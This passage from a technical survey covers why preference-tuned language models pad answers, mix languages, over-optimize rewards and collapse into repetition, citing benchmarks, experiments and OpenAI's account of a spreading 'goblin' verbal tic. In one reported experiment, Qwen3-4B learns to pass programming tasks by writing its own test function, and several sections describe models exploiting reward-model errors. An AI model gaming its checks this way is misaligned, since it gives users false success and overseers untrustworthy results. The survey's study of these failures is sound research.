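*Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses this version for an OLMo 2 model, with $\beta = 5$. Because the loss divides by length, each nat counts for 0.05 in a 100-token answer and about 0.017 in a 300-token answer, both less than under the usual $\beta$ of 0.1. Dividing by length also changes how far the model can move from its reference, so a developer who switches to this loss has to choose $\beta$ again.

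The Olmo 3 developers instead changed the data, limiting the length difference between the two responses in their chat and multi-turn pairs to 100 tokens. This substantially shortened the model's answers. But balancing lengths doesn't remove other shortcuts. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* found that formatting habits, such as bold text, could still distinguish the stronger model's answers from the weaker one's when length couldn't.

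### What shorter answers cost

A length penalty can remove useful text. The Ling team reports in *Every FLOP Counts* that adding length regularization to DPO shortened answers without improving overall results. Standard DPO did better, particularly in mathematics and coding. The team attributes this to the penalty weakening training on hard problems, which often need long solutions. The team gives no scores for this comparison, so the size of the loss is unknown.

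The formula for the penalty makes the explanation plausible. At $\alpha = 0.01$, every 100 extra tokens lower the reward by one point. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer with a one-point advantage wins 73% of comparisons. A solution that is 400 tokens longer than another must be good enough to win 98% of comparisons before the penalty just to match the other's reward after it. A penalty of that size may be sensible for small talk but not for a proof, and the formula applies the same penalty per token to both.

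Limiting length also lowered Olmo 3's scores on the mathematics tests AIME and MATH. The developers accepted this because their own testers almost always preferred the shorter, more direct model. But after the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model that had started with shorter answers performed better. The developers suggest that it made better use of the 8,000 tokens allowed per answer during that stage.

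### How much chat models over-answer

In January 2026, Borisov and colleagues released YapBench, a benchmark of 304 English prompts that need only a very short reply. It has 60 unclear or empty messages, such as "42", where a model should briefly ask what the user wants. Another 126 prompts ask for simple facts, and 118 ask for one line of code or a single command. For each prompt, the researchers wrote the shortest answer that is still correct and clear. The score is the number of characters beyond that answer:

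$$\text{YapScore} = \max(0,\; L - B)$$

where $L$ is the length of the model's answer and $B$ that of the shortest sufficient one. The overall YapIndex takes the median score in each of the three categories and averages them. The table shows six of the 76 results.

| Model | Unclear messages | Facts | One-line code | YapIndex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 50 | 21 | 87 |
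| Claude Opus 4.5 | 218 | 51 | 23 | 97 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 335 | 87 | 257 | 226 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 235 | 303 | 741 | 426 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,200 | 986 | 2,096 | 1,427 |

Newer models tended to write more excess text, but the correlation with release date was weak, at 0.21. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which dates from 2023, wrote the least, and GLM-4.5 wrote the most, about 63 times as much. The amount also varied with the type of prompt. GPT-5 had the lowest median of any model on factual questions, at 8.5 excess characters, but its median on unclear messages was 272.5. The benchmark doesn't check whether answers are correct, on the assumption that the questions are easy for any chat model.

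These results can't show whether preference fine-tuning caused the extra text. SFT examples, reinforcement learning and inference settings can all change the length of a model's answers. Switching on reasoning mode cut DeepSeek V3.2's score from 426 to 215 but raised Qwen-Plus's from 267 to 800, although the count leaves out separately reported reasoning text. To attribute length to preference fine-tuning, someone would have to run the same prompts on checkpoints from before and after each training stage. *Olmo 3* compares ability this way, reporting benchmark scores for the SFT, DPO and final models.

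### When a longer answer is better

The best argument for longer answers is that writing things out helps a model get them right. Yamamoto and Kawahara found evidence for this with their own training method. Many of their rejected responses were factually correct and differed from the chosen ones only in style, so they reversed the preference in those pairs, which raised the probability of the longer answers. At its best checkpoint, the model wrote 200 words on average, recalling the story before choosing an answer, and scored 59.2%, compared with 56.2% before preference training and 57.3% for the SamPO model, which gave two-word answers. On questions that only the model with longer answers got right, the recalled passage typically contained the answer.

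The benefit had a limit. By the end of training, 14% of the model's outputs ran to the maximum length. Most of these gave an answer near the start and then repeated a sentence, which can't have improved the answer. Of the maximum-length outputs that followed the required format, 44.5% were correct, compared with 60% of the outputs that ended normally.

Preference data alone can't show how much length is desirable. Ferrara and colleagues prove that a set of votes looks the same whether longer answers are really better or all the annotators share an equal bias towards them. A developer has to decide this separately or use other evidence, such as whether the extra text makes answers more accurate. A short answer is already sufficient for YapBench's prompts, so almost all the extra length there is drift, but in mathematics the same growth may be worth having.

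Average length can rise even when typical answers don't get longer. In a second experiment by Yamamoto and Kawahara, on facts that change over time, standard DPO raised the average answer length from 6 words to 40, while the median fell from 4 to 3. Nearly 2% of the answers exceeded 1,000 words, and these accounted for at least 19 of the 40 words in the average.

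## Switching and mixing languages

A model that answers a Korean question in English has made an error, even if every fact in the answer is right. Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, call this "language confusion" and describe three forms: the whole answer is in the wrong language, the answer changes language partway, or single foreign words appear in otherwise correct text. The term excludes the deliberate mixing that is normal among bilingual speakers. It does not imply a particular cause, and stray foreign characters sometimes come from a fault in the software that runs the model.

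### How to count the errors

Marchisio and colleagues split each answer into lines and run a language identifier (a program that recognises the language of a text) on every line of more than four words. The line-level pass rate is the share of answers with no line in the wrong language. An answer entirely in English and an answer with one English line both fail, so this rate doesn't separate the first two forms of confusion, but the share of all lines in the right language helps to do so.

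Language identifiers are unreliable on single words, so the word-level test is cruder. In answers written in languages that don't use the Latin alphabet, such as Arabic or Japanese, it searches for common English words. In answers written in Latin-alphabet languages, it looks for characters from other scripts, so it misses a Spanish word in a French answer.

The word-level pass rate covers only answers that have already passed the line test, so the two rates make sense only together. If 10 of 100 answers contain a line in the wrong language, and 9 of the other 90 contain a stray word, the line-level and word-level rates are both 90%. If 99 of 100 answers to Arabic prompts are entirely in English and the other one is clean, the word-level rate is 100% and the line-level rate is 1%.

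### The Language Confusion Benchmark

The benchmark that Marchisio and colleagues built from these measures covers 15 languages. In 2,600 prompts, the user writes in one language and implicitly expects an answer in the same language. Another 4,500 prompts are in English and ask for an answer in a different language.

Results varied widely among models from 2023 and 2024. On the first kind of prompt, GPT-4 Turbo had a line-level pass rate of 99.3%, while Meta's Llama 3 70B Instruct had 46.0%, mostly because it answered in English. Its successor, Llama 3.1, reached 99.0%. On explicit requests for another language, GPT-4 Turbo scored 90.3%, Llama 3 scored 30.3% and Llama 3.1 scored 81.4%.

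Llama 3's problem came from its tuning. Across six languages, the base model's pass rate was 94.7%, and the instruction-tuned version's was 12.1%. In Korean the rate fell from 98.8% to zero. Marchisio and colleagues suspected that the tuning data was mostly English, and tested this idea on a base model from their own company, Cohere. They tuned one copy on English data alone and another on a mix in which 10% of the SFT data and 50% of the preference data was multilingual.

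| Pass rate | English SFT | then English preference tuning | Multilingual SFT | then multilingual preference tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same language: lines | 77.8% | 74.3% | 98.3% | 98.9% |
| Same language: words | 96.2% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 93.4% |
| Requested language: lines | 78.3% | 85.7% | 78.2% | 89.4% |
| Requested language: words | 91.7% | 87.4% | 90.0% | 86.9% |

A small amount of multilingual SFT data almost eliminated wrong-language lines when users wrote in their own language. Preference tuning had little further effect on those lines and made models better at following explicit requests for another language. But preference tuning also lowered the word-level rate in all four comparisons. With English-only data, the share of same-language answers containing a stray word rose from 3.8% to 9.1%.

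The word-level rate covers only answers that pass the line test, so it can fall when a model starts to pass that test on difficult prompts. This may explain part of the decline on explicit requests, but not the decline from 96.2% to 90.9%, because in that case fewer answers passed the line test after preference tuning.

Length is harder to rule out as an explanation. A longer answer has more chances to include a stray foreign word, and preference fine-tuning often lengthens answers. If each token had a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a foreign word, 96% of 40-token answers would be clean, but only 90% of answers at the benchmark's 100-token limit would be. The number of foreign words per word of output would show whether the models mixed languages more often or just wrote longer answers.

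### Sampling at uncertain positions

Sampling settings also affect mixing. A higher temperature makes the model more likely to choose unlikely tokens. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 lowered the word-level pass rate of Cohere's Command R from 97.2% to 86.5% overall, and from 96.9% to 74.5% in Japanese.

Marchisio and colleagues use the words "the quick brown" to illustrate how sampling can cause a language switch. The model samples from the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 75%. At a temperature of 1, this set includes the Chinese word for "fox", which has a 16% chance of being chosen. At a temperature of 0.5, the set no longer includes that word. In 15 real answers to Chinese prompts, the set averaged 3.6 tokens at the nine positions where the model switched language and 1.6 tokens elsewhere.

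Lowering the temperature doesn't always help. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) tested Qwen3-8B on text chosen to provoke confusion and found that the wrong-language token was the model's first choice at 57% of the confusion points, so always picking the most probable token would make those errors certain. But a token in the right language was among the top three 99% of the time, so blocking the wrong language during decoding would nearly always leave a good alternative.

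Searching for more probable answers can make wrong-language answers more common. When Marchisio and colleagues used beam search with ten candidates on Command R, the model produced fewer stray words, but its line-level pass rate on explicit requests for another language fell from 74.1% to 68.4%. The most probable whole answer was evidently more often in the wrong language.

### Preference training against confusion

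Preference losses can also reduce language confusion if the rejected answers are in the wrong language. In *Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs*, Lee, Woo and colleagues (2025) trained two small models on Korean prompts with a Korean chosen response and an English rejected one. They used ORPO, which combines SFT on the chosen response with a penalty on the rejected one. They counted the answers in which more than 90% of the sentences were almost entirely Korean.

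At a temperature of 1.2, ORPO raised this share from 0.5% to 96.8% in OLMo2-7B. SFT alone also reached 96.8%, and DPO reached 52.1%. ORPO's penalty therefore had no measurable effect on the model's output beyond that of SFT, although it did make the model assign much lower probability to mixed-language text it was given. Lee and colleagues had suspected that language confusion persists because ordinary training never penalises it. The SFT result counts against that explanation, at least for the whole-English answers in their training pairs.

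*TLPO* (Choo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared more methods on four models and four languages, and also measured the damage to other abilities. Its method, also called TLPO, finds the first wrong-language token in an answer. Among the 16 most probable tokens at that position, it lowers the probability of those that lead to the wrong language and raises the probability of the others, roughly preserving their relative probabilities. The table shows the share of answers without a wrong-language word, and average accuracy on ten tests. The strict version also counts English words as errors.

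| Method | Clean answers | Accuracy | Clean answers, strict | Accuracy, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 96.7% | 58.4% | 63.3% | 58.2% |
| SFT | 99.1% | 50.7% | 47.2% | 50.7% |
| DPO | 98.3% | 55.9% | 72.7% | 54.6% |
| ORPO | 97.3% | 55.1% | 69.8% | 54.6% |
| TLPO | 99.2% | 58.1% | 77.6% | 56.2% |

DPO beat ORPO here, but Lee and colleagues found the reverse, so neither method is reliably better at reducing language confusion. The measured loss of ability also depends on the test. SFT cut accuracy on English school mathematics from 78.5% to 59.4% but left accuracy on a multiple-choice science test unchanged. Lee and colleagues found no significant loss of ability, but they used only a Korean multiple-choice test.

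Choo and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 for an answer in the right language and −1 otherwise. The answers kept getting shorter, so they abandoned the run. A reward for language alone favors short answers, because they contain fewer places where the model could switch to the wrong language.

Developers have used the same approach for narrower faults. *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026) describes a model for Hebrew and English that tended to continue in the language of a long search result instead of the user's. Its developers generated answers with an extra instruction naming the right language, then removed the instruction from the preference pairs so that DPO could teach the model to behave as if the instruction were there.

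### Rewards for correct answers only

The best-known case of language mixing comes from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, not from preference fine-tuning. The Chinese company DeepSeek used this method to train R1-Zero, an experimental reasoning model. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and in the required format. The model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning.

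In DeepSeek's training, the model writes 16 answers to each question, and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more probable. This isn't preference fine-tuning, because it uses no chosen and rejected responses and no judge of quality. If four of the 16 answers are correct and three of those mix languages, training reinforces the mixing along with the mathematics. A KL penalty should restrain such drift, but DeepSeek set its coefficient very low, at 0.001, and replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps. The model could therefore move far from its original behavior in stages.

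For R1 itself, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward to the total:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words}}$$

DeepSeek tested this reward on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. Language consistency gradually declined during training without the reward but stayed stable with it. With the reward, mathematics scores were comparable and coding scores were slightly worse. DeepSeek kept it because people found the output more readable.

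Such a reward can reduce accuracy. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 point. A correct solution with no words in the target language then earns the same total, 1 point, as a wrong solution written entirely in it. If the model reasons better in English, switching to English makes it more likely to earn the point for a correct answer but lowers its language reward.

*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) measured this conflict by training small models on translated school mathematics problems. In Llama-3.2-3B, training in Ukrainian reduced the share of Ukrainian words in the reasoning from 82.9% to 0.3%, while accuracy rose from 53.8% to 70.9%. A language-consistency reward almost completely prevented the switch, with a modest loss of accuracy. Training the same model in Chinese barely changed the language of its reasoning; its earlier training data had contained more Chinese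 than Ukrainian text.

Language switching also depended on the difficulty of the training problems. Qwen-2.5-1.5B kept 94.0% of its words in Korean when trained on easy problems, but only 14.5% when the training included harder ones. The researchers argue that the model occasionally uses English, succeeds more often when it does, and so shifts towards it.

Mixing languages during reasoning can be useful. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* traced mixing mainly to this kind of reinforcement learning, and found that a model scored significantly higher on a mathematics test when it could use both English and Chinese than when it had to use only one. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that forcing models to reason in Latin or Chinese script improved their results on questions in other scripts. In *Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025), a consistency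 reward kept a model trained on German problems in the right language up to 99.9% of the time, but lowered its performance. Users still need to be able to read the final answer, so a developer may want to control the language of the answer but not of the reasoning.

### Judges that overlook language

The reinforcement learning experiments show that a model can switch languages when its reward doesn't depend on language, because making the reward depend on language prevented the switch. Preference fine-tuning could have the same weakness if its judges overlook the language of a response.

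*MM-Eval* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language-model judges penalise mixed languages, using 1,203 pairs of answers in seven languages. Each pair had a good answer and a copy into which GPT-4o had inserted foreign words. A judge that ignored the insertions would pick the clean answer half the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo picked it in 54% of pairs, GPT-4o in 69% and GPT-4 in 83%. The best judge, an open model trained for evaluation, reached 98%.

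Even GPT-4o favoured the clean answer more than twice as often as the mixed one, so training on its judgments should still discourage mixing, though less strongly. A judge that overlooks foreign words gives the model no incentive to write them. In the mathematics experiments, the incentive was greater success in English. Son and colleagues tested only the judges, not models trained on their choices, so inattentive judging remains a plausible but untested cause of mixing after preference fine-tuning. It also applies more to RLHF, where the model can start using another language while sampling, than to DPO on fixed pairs in one language.

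### Preference data in few languages

Experiments by Marchisio and colleagues directly support English-heavy tuning as a cause of wrong-language answers, because changing the tuning data changed the errors. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) reports a consistent result. Llama3-8B often switched to English, while a version with multilingual instruction tuning rarely did.

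But most of the difference arose during SFT. Preference tuning lowered the line-level pass rate by only 3.5 points with English data and raised it by only 0.6 points with multilingual data. To isolate the effect of preference tuning, an experiment would have to start from the same multilingual SFT model and vary only the languages of the preference pairs.

The case is weaker for single foreign words, which became more common after preference tuning even with multilingual data, though the increase was smaller than with English data. However, *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (2024) found that English-only preference data improved the quality of answers in other languages, and that adding more languages improved them further. The study measured how often judges preferred the answers, not which language the models used.

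### Translations that gain probability

Another possible cause is likelihood displacement. If training makes the intended word less probable, its translation might become more probable, because the two have similar meanings and perhaps similar output vectors. Marchisio and colleagues similarly propose that common English words lose probability during preference tuning while rare or unseen tokens gain it. They cite findings by Yan and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues that DPO can shift probability to answers outside the data.

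This explanation fits their results poorly. The word-level figures count English words in Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Chinese text. If English preference tuning made common English words less probable, these errors should have become rarer, unless the English words that appeared were rare in the preference data.

The squeezing effect also doesn't easily explain why Command R switched languages. It makes likely tokens more likely, but Command R tended to switch at positions where several tokens were competing. Squeezing could, however, make mixing worse in a model like Qwen3-8B, where the foreign word is often already the most likely.

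Training on some words can change the probability of other words in the same language, as well as words with similar meanings. Choo and colleagues took 100 prompts for which three of the model's eight most probable tokens were in the wrong language, and trained only on those eight. Other wrong-language tokens also became less probable, which suggests that the model represents the language as something the words share.

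Both answers in an ordinary preference pair are in the same language, so their opposing effects on the model's choice of language should largely cancel. The remaining effect could still favour a foreign word, but none of these studies measured the probability of translations before and after DPO, so there is not yet even a correlation to support this explanation.

### Language control inside the model

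Preference fine-tuning might also weaken whatever keeps a model replying in the user's language after SFT. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) shows that such a control exists in at least two small models, Qwen 3.5-2B and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

Srivastav recorded the models' hidden vectors for 20,000 pairs of sentences with the same meaning in two languages. At each layer, he looked for the single direction that best separated the languages. He then added a push in that direction while the model was writing:

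$$h' = h + \alpha\, \Delta\, d$$

Here $h$ is the hidden vector, $d$ the direction, $\Delta$ the average distance between the two languages along it, and $\alpha$ the strength of the push. At layer 17 of Qwen's 24 layers, with $\alpha = 3$, 95% of the characters in answers to English prompts were Chinese, up from zero. At layer 18, with $\alpha = 5$, 99% were Chinese, compared with only 3% for an equally strong push in a random direction. The method also worked between English and Spanish, so it did more than select a script. In one example, steering changed a refusal from Spanish to English without making the model comply.

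Removing the language component at the last layer reduced the Chinese share of Qwen's answers to Chinese prompts from 89% to 18%, and the model mostly wrote English instead. Tuning might therefore send a model back to English just by weakening the signal for the other language. But models don't always default to English. *OLA* found that when users mixed English with another language, models reliably answered in the other language when users expected it, but much less reliably in English when users expected that.

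The steering results are strong evidence that this direction controls language, because Srivastav intervened on it directly. But he changed no weights and didn't compare models from before and after preference fine-tuning, so his results aren't evidence that tuning damages the direction. In the benchmark results, multilingual preference tuning left the line-level pass rate almost unchanged, which suggests little damage to the choice of language overall.

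Steering too strongly can replace one degenerate output with another. Steering at the last layer of both models tended to cause repetition. Weaker steering there, with $\alpha = 0.5$, still gave 98% Chinese characters and little repetition, so strength seems to matter as well as layer.

The loops probably occur because the last layer feeds almost directly into the token scores. Applying the same push at every step raises the score of token $z$ by roughly $\alpha\Delta\langle W_z, d\rangle$, where $W_z$ is the token's output vector, regardless of the preceding text. Once this increase outweighs the differences that come from context, the same few tokens score highest at every step. Every push that Srivastav tried at that layer produced almost entirely Chinese characters, so a test that checked only the output's language would have passed the loops too.

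## Training with an explicit reward: which failures remain

DeepSeek's reasoning model began mixing languages even though its training used no pairs of chosen and rejected responses, so relative-likelihood objectives can't be the only cause of degenerate output. Reinforcement learning removes one weakness of DPO because it trains on answers the model has just written, but the result depends on how well the reward scores those answers.

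If a model loops in one answer out of 100 and training samples 16 answers to each prompt, about 15% of prompts will produce at least one loop. If loops get a low score, training makes them rarer, even though nobody added loops to the data. Liquid AI's penalty for repeated phrases worked this way. If a looping answer scores as well as any other, only the KL penalty discourages it. If it scores better, training makes loops more common.

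### When the score rises and quality falls

A reward model learns from a limited number of judgments, so it overrates some answers. Training favors high-scoring answers, including the overrated ones. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes over-optimization as the stage at which a higher learned score comes with lower true quality.

In 2023, Gao and colleagues measured the effect of optimising against a learned reward model, using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained other reward models on the gold model's judgments, optimised against those, and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score first rose with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, then fell.

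Aouad and colleagues worked out how far a given amount of preference data can take a model. They treat training as choosing among responses whose true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The average gain can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons and $p$ the share of all responses that are possible answers to a given prompt. Once $K$ is larger than the logarithm, moving further from the starting model can't raise this ceiling and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. More data helps slowly. With $p = 0.5$, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling set by the data by only 41%. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a curve of this shape explained 97–99% of the variation in quality. But those experiments selected or reweighted answers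 that a fixed model had already written, so they test the limits of the reward more than the effects of training.

Accuracy can start to fall early in training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method used to train DeepSeek's reasoning models. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the average training score rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 33%. In a larger comparison at the end of training, the model got 141 examples wrong that it had previously got right, and only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers had grown by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. Reinforcement learning can therefore increase padding too, even without DPO's sum over the tokens of two answers.

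### The same curve without a reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimization in models with between 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. The models were trained with DPO, IPO or SLiC, which are losses on preference pairs that don't use a separate reward model.

Newer experiments also show that optimizing too aggressively with DPO is harmful. In *GAW-PO* (2026), DPO's average benchmark score peaked near $\beta = 0.02$, and at the smallest value tested the model lost almost all of its performance. A version that weighted tokens differently kept improving as $\beta$ shrank. This suggests that the model could still learn from the preference data, and that how DPO distributes its updates over tokens caused at least part of the collapse.

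*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) objects that RLHF and DPO have different problems. In RLHF, the model writes unfamiliar answers and the reward model overrates them. DPO has no reward model, so the paper attributes its decline to ordinary overfitting, in which the model fits the training pairs at the expense of new ones.

Overfitting does occur. *LatentCP-DPO* (2026) reports DPO runs on a small Qwen model with 20% of the preference labels deliberately reversed. Between the fourth and eighth pass over the data, the training loss fell from 0.33 to 0.11, but accuracy on unseen pairs fell from 57.1% to 54.1%. The loss on unseen pairs rose from 0.68 to 0.73, worse than the 0.69 from rating every pair 50:50.

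Overfitting can't explain results in which a model gets better at ranking unseen pairs but writes worse. Li and colleagues compared 17 Llama-2 runs on UltraFeedback. The better a run ranked unseen pairs, the less often two outside reward models preferred its answers to the base model's, with correlations of −0.78 and −0.79. The runs used different losses, so their results don't trace a single curve of rising and falling quality.

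A comparison within one recipe is more convincing. Li and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with SimPO, starting from a public SFT model. The two reward models scored its answers higher than the SFT model's on 63–65% of prompts after the usual amount of training, but on only 33–34% after three times as much. None of the samples from the longer run was repetitive or nearly empty, so a test for loops would have missed the decline. Ordinary DPO, which they started from a base model, declined much less. Its win rate over that model was 68% after the usual amount of training and 66% after three times as much.

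The runs that did collapse into repetition did so because training had added nearly the same vector to the model's final hidden state at every position, in both chosen and rejected responses. The relative loss barely restrains this change. In the four runs where Li and colleagues measured its effect, the vector lowered the log-probability of both responses by 15 to 65 nats per token but changed the margin between them by no more than 2.7 on average. Like the strong steering in Srivastav's experiments, such a vector can make the same token the top choice at almost every position.

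Adding the vector to an untrained model made it repeat the same token. Subtracting half of the vector's effect on the token scores in a collapsed model reduced the share of degenerate answers from 100% to zero on 60 test prompts. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation between probabilities and loops. However, the loss in that experiment keeps increasing the margin until it reaches about 42 nats per token, whereas DPO at its usual setting stops at about 0.3.

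Reinforcement learning would sample the repeated token and score it, but an explicit reward has advantages beyond fresh samples. Shi and colleagues study the case where the language model can't represent the ideal policy but the reward model can represent the true reward. With unlimited data, RLHF then finds the best policy the language model can represent, while DPO can miss it even when it trains on new samples from the current model.

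### How goblins spread through ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an odd habit that a model learned from a reward. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar. OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked that the check include those words. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not look alarming at the time.

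Mentions of the creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found them concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Its system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) asked for a playful, wise mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

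The prompt explained some of this but not why mentions seemed to grow from one model to the next. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to examine answers the model had written during reinforcement learning, comparing those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with those containing neither for each task. One reward, meant to encourage the Nerdy style, stood out because it gave higher scores to the answers with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets.

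Comparing answers to the same task rules out that goblins simply came up more often in tasks with higher scores. It doesn't prove that the word itself earned the extra reward, because answers that mention goblins may also be more playful in other ways. Swapping only the word and rescoring the answer would have tested this. OpenAI also doesn't say how large the score difference was.

A small difference could have been enough. At the optimum of the RLHF objective, a bonus of $b$ multiplies an answer's odds by $\exp(b/\beta)$. Suppose that 1% of answers mention a creature, that the mention adds 0.2 to the score, and that $\beta$ is 0.1. The share of answers with a creature then rises to about 7%, even though the KL penalty is working as intended. (These numbers are invented.)

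OpenAI applied the reward only to training with the Nerdy prompt, but mentions of goblins without the prompt rose by nearly the same relative proportion as mentions with it. The habit could also spread through later SFT, because developers reuse a model's answers as training examples. If a model mentions goblins more often, more of those examples contain goblins, and the next round of training reinforces the habit. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

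OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned creatures less often. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of the training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which was already in training. That model never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. For Codex, OpenAI resorted to adding an instruction to the prompt not to mention them.

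This is a mild, borderline case of degeneration. An answer with one "little goblin" in it still answers the question, and the fault is visible only across many answers. The habit's spread is unusually well documented, because OpenAI knew exactly where the reward applied and also measured the habit outside that setting.

### Habits that escape their prompt

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) reproduced the goblin mentions in a small open model, using SFT instead of a reward. They trained it on answers that mention goblins, always with the same persona prompt. Averaged over three personas, 63.8% of its answers then mentioned goblins under the training prompt, compared with 0.4% under other prompts.

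The result changed when the model had first learned the habit without a system prompt. After the same persona training, 72.8% of answers mentioned goblins under the persona prompt and 68.0% under the others. The first round alone had produced 46.4%, so the persona training added more than 20 points under the other prompts, where it had previously added almost nothing. If later SFT at OpenAI included goblin answers without the Nerdy prompt, it could have made the habit spread to other prompts in the same way during further persona training.

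OpenAI also saw the habit spread during reinforcement learning, and another experiment by Zhao and colleagues is closer to that setting. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on programming problems where it could earn full marks by defining its own test function, always using a prompt that described an expert Python programmer. After training, the model cheated in 49.8% of its answers under that prompt and in 53.6% under a prompt that told it not to cheat.

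An ordinary KL penalty eliminated the cheating but also most of the improvement in programming. The base model solved 38.0% of problems under the programmer prompt. Training raised this to 45.4% without a penalty, but only to 40.7% with the KL penalty. It worked better to apply the penalty only to changes in the model's answers without a system prompt, which gave 0.2% cheating and 44.2% accuracy. Accuracy varied by several points between runs, so the difference between 45.4% and 44.2% means little.

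### When correct answers gain too little

GRPO compares several answers to the same question. It takes each answer's reward, subtracts the group's average and divides by the standard deviation. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and a share $p$ of the group is correct, the weights are

$$A_{\text{correct}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

If six of eight answers are correct, each correct answer gets a weight of 0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. Every token in an answer gets the same weight, so when a solution is wrong because of one slip near the end, training also pushes down the probability of the correct steps before it.

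Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, tested what this does to the correct answers. With each of three models (0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters), they sampled eight solutions per mathematics problem and kept the problems with both correct and wrong solutions. For each problem they reset the model, made a single GRPO update and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct solutions. It often rose only slightly and sometimes fell, which they call "lazy likelihood displacement".

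The probability of correct solutions usually rose much more when the researchers did not also train the model to make wrong solutions less likely. The problems with the smallest gains tended to have wrong solutions that were almost right. In one example, the question was how many odd numbers below 30 are prime. A wrong solution followed the right method but stopped its list of odd numbers at 27, so it missed 29 and answered eight instead of nine. Lowering the probability of that solution also lowers the probability of "odd", "prime" and "intersection", which the correct solution needs.

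This explanation is close to the one Razin and colleagues gave for DPO, and the mathematics extends theirs. Sampling answers from the current model doesn't solve the problem, because GRPO already does that.

Leaving out the wrong answers isn't the best remedy. When Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on correct solutions only, it averaged 39.8% on five mathematics tests, compared with 41.1% for standard GRPO. Wrong answers evidently contain useful information, even though some of their tokens do harm.

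The token-level fix keeps the wrong answers and reduces the penalty on the harmful tokens. It scores the token at position $k'$ of a wrong answer by

$$s_{k'} = \sum_{i}\sum_{k} \alpha_{k,k'}\,\langle h_{i,k},\, h_{k'}\rangle$$

$h_{i,k}$ is the hidden vector from which the model predicts token $k$ of correct answer $i$, and $h_{k'}$ is the corresponding vector for the wrong answer. The coefficient $\alpha_{k,k'}$ measures how similar the model's prediction errors are at the two positions. A high score means that pushing the token down would also lower the probability of correct answers. In the single-update test, removing the penalty from high-scoring tokens increased the gain of the correct answers in all three models, and by much more than removing it from the same number of random tokens. The table shows the average accuracy after full training.

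| Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with the token fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 9.5% | 11.7% | 12.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 23.1% | 27.0% | 28.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.4% | 33.9% | 36.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.1% | 41.1% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, harder training problems | 19.1% | 37.8% | 39.6% |

The improvement is consistent but small, and the tests are short. In the fourth row, most of the 0.8-point gain comes from one more correct answer on AIME, which has 30 problems. The effect on the probabilities is better established than the effect on accuracy.

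### From lost probability to nonsense

The effect is more serious when a model learns to use a search engine. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained four Qwen2.5 models with 3 or 7 billion parameters to look up facts before answering. With standard GRPO, all four collapsed within 300 steps. In one run, the probability of correct answers declined steadily between steps 60 and 120 while the reward was still rising. The probability then dropped sharply, the updates became very large and the reward fell.

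By step 140, the first search in about 60% of wrong answers had found the same documents as a correct answer, so training was penalising a step that the model needed. Eventually, the model wrote meaningless tokens instead of its first search.

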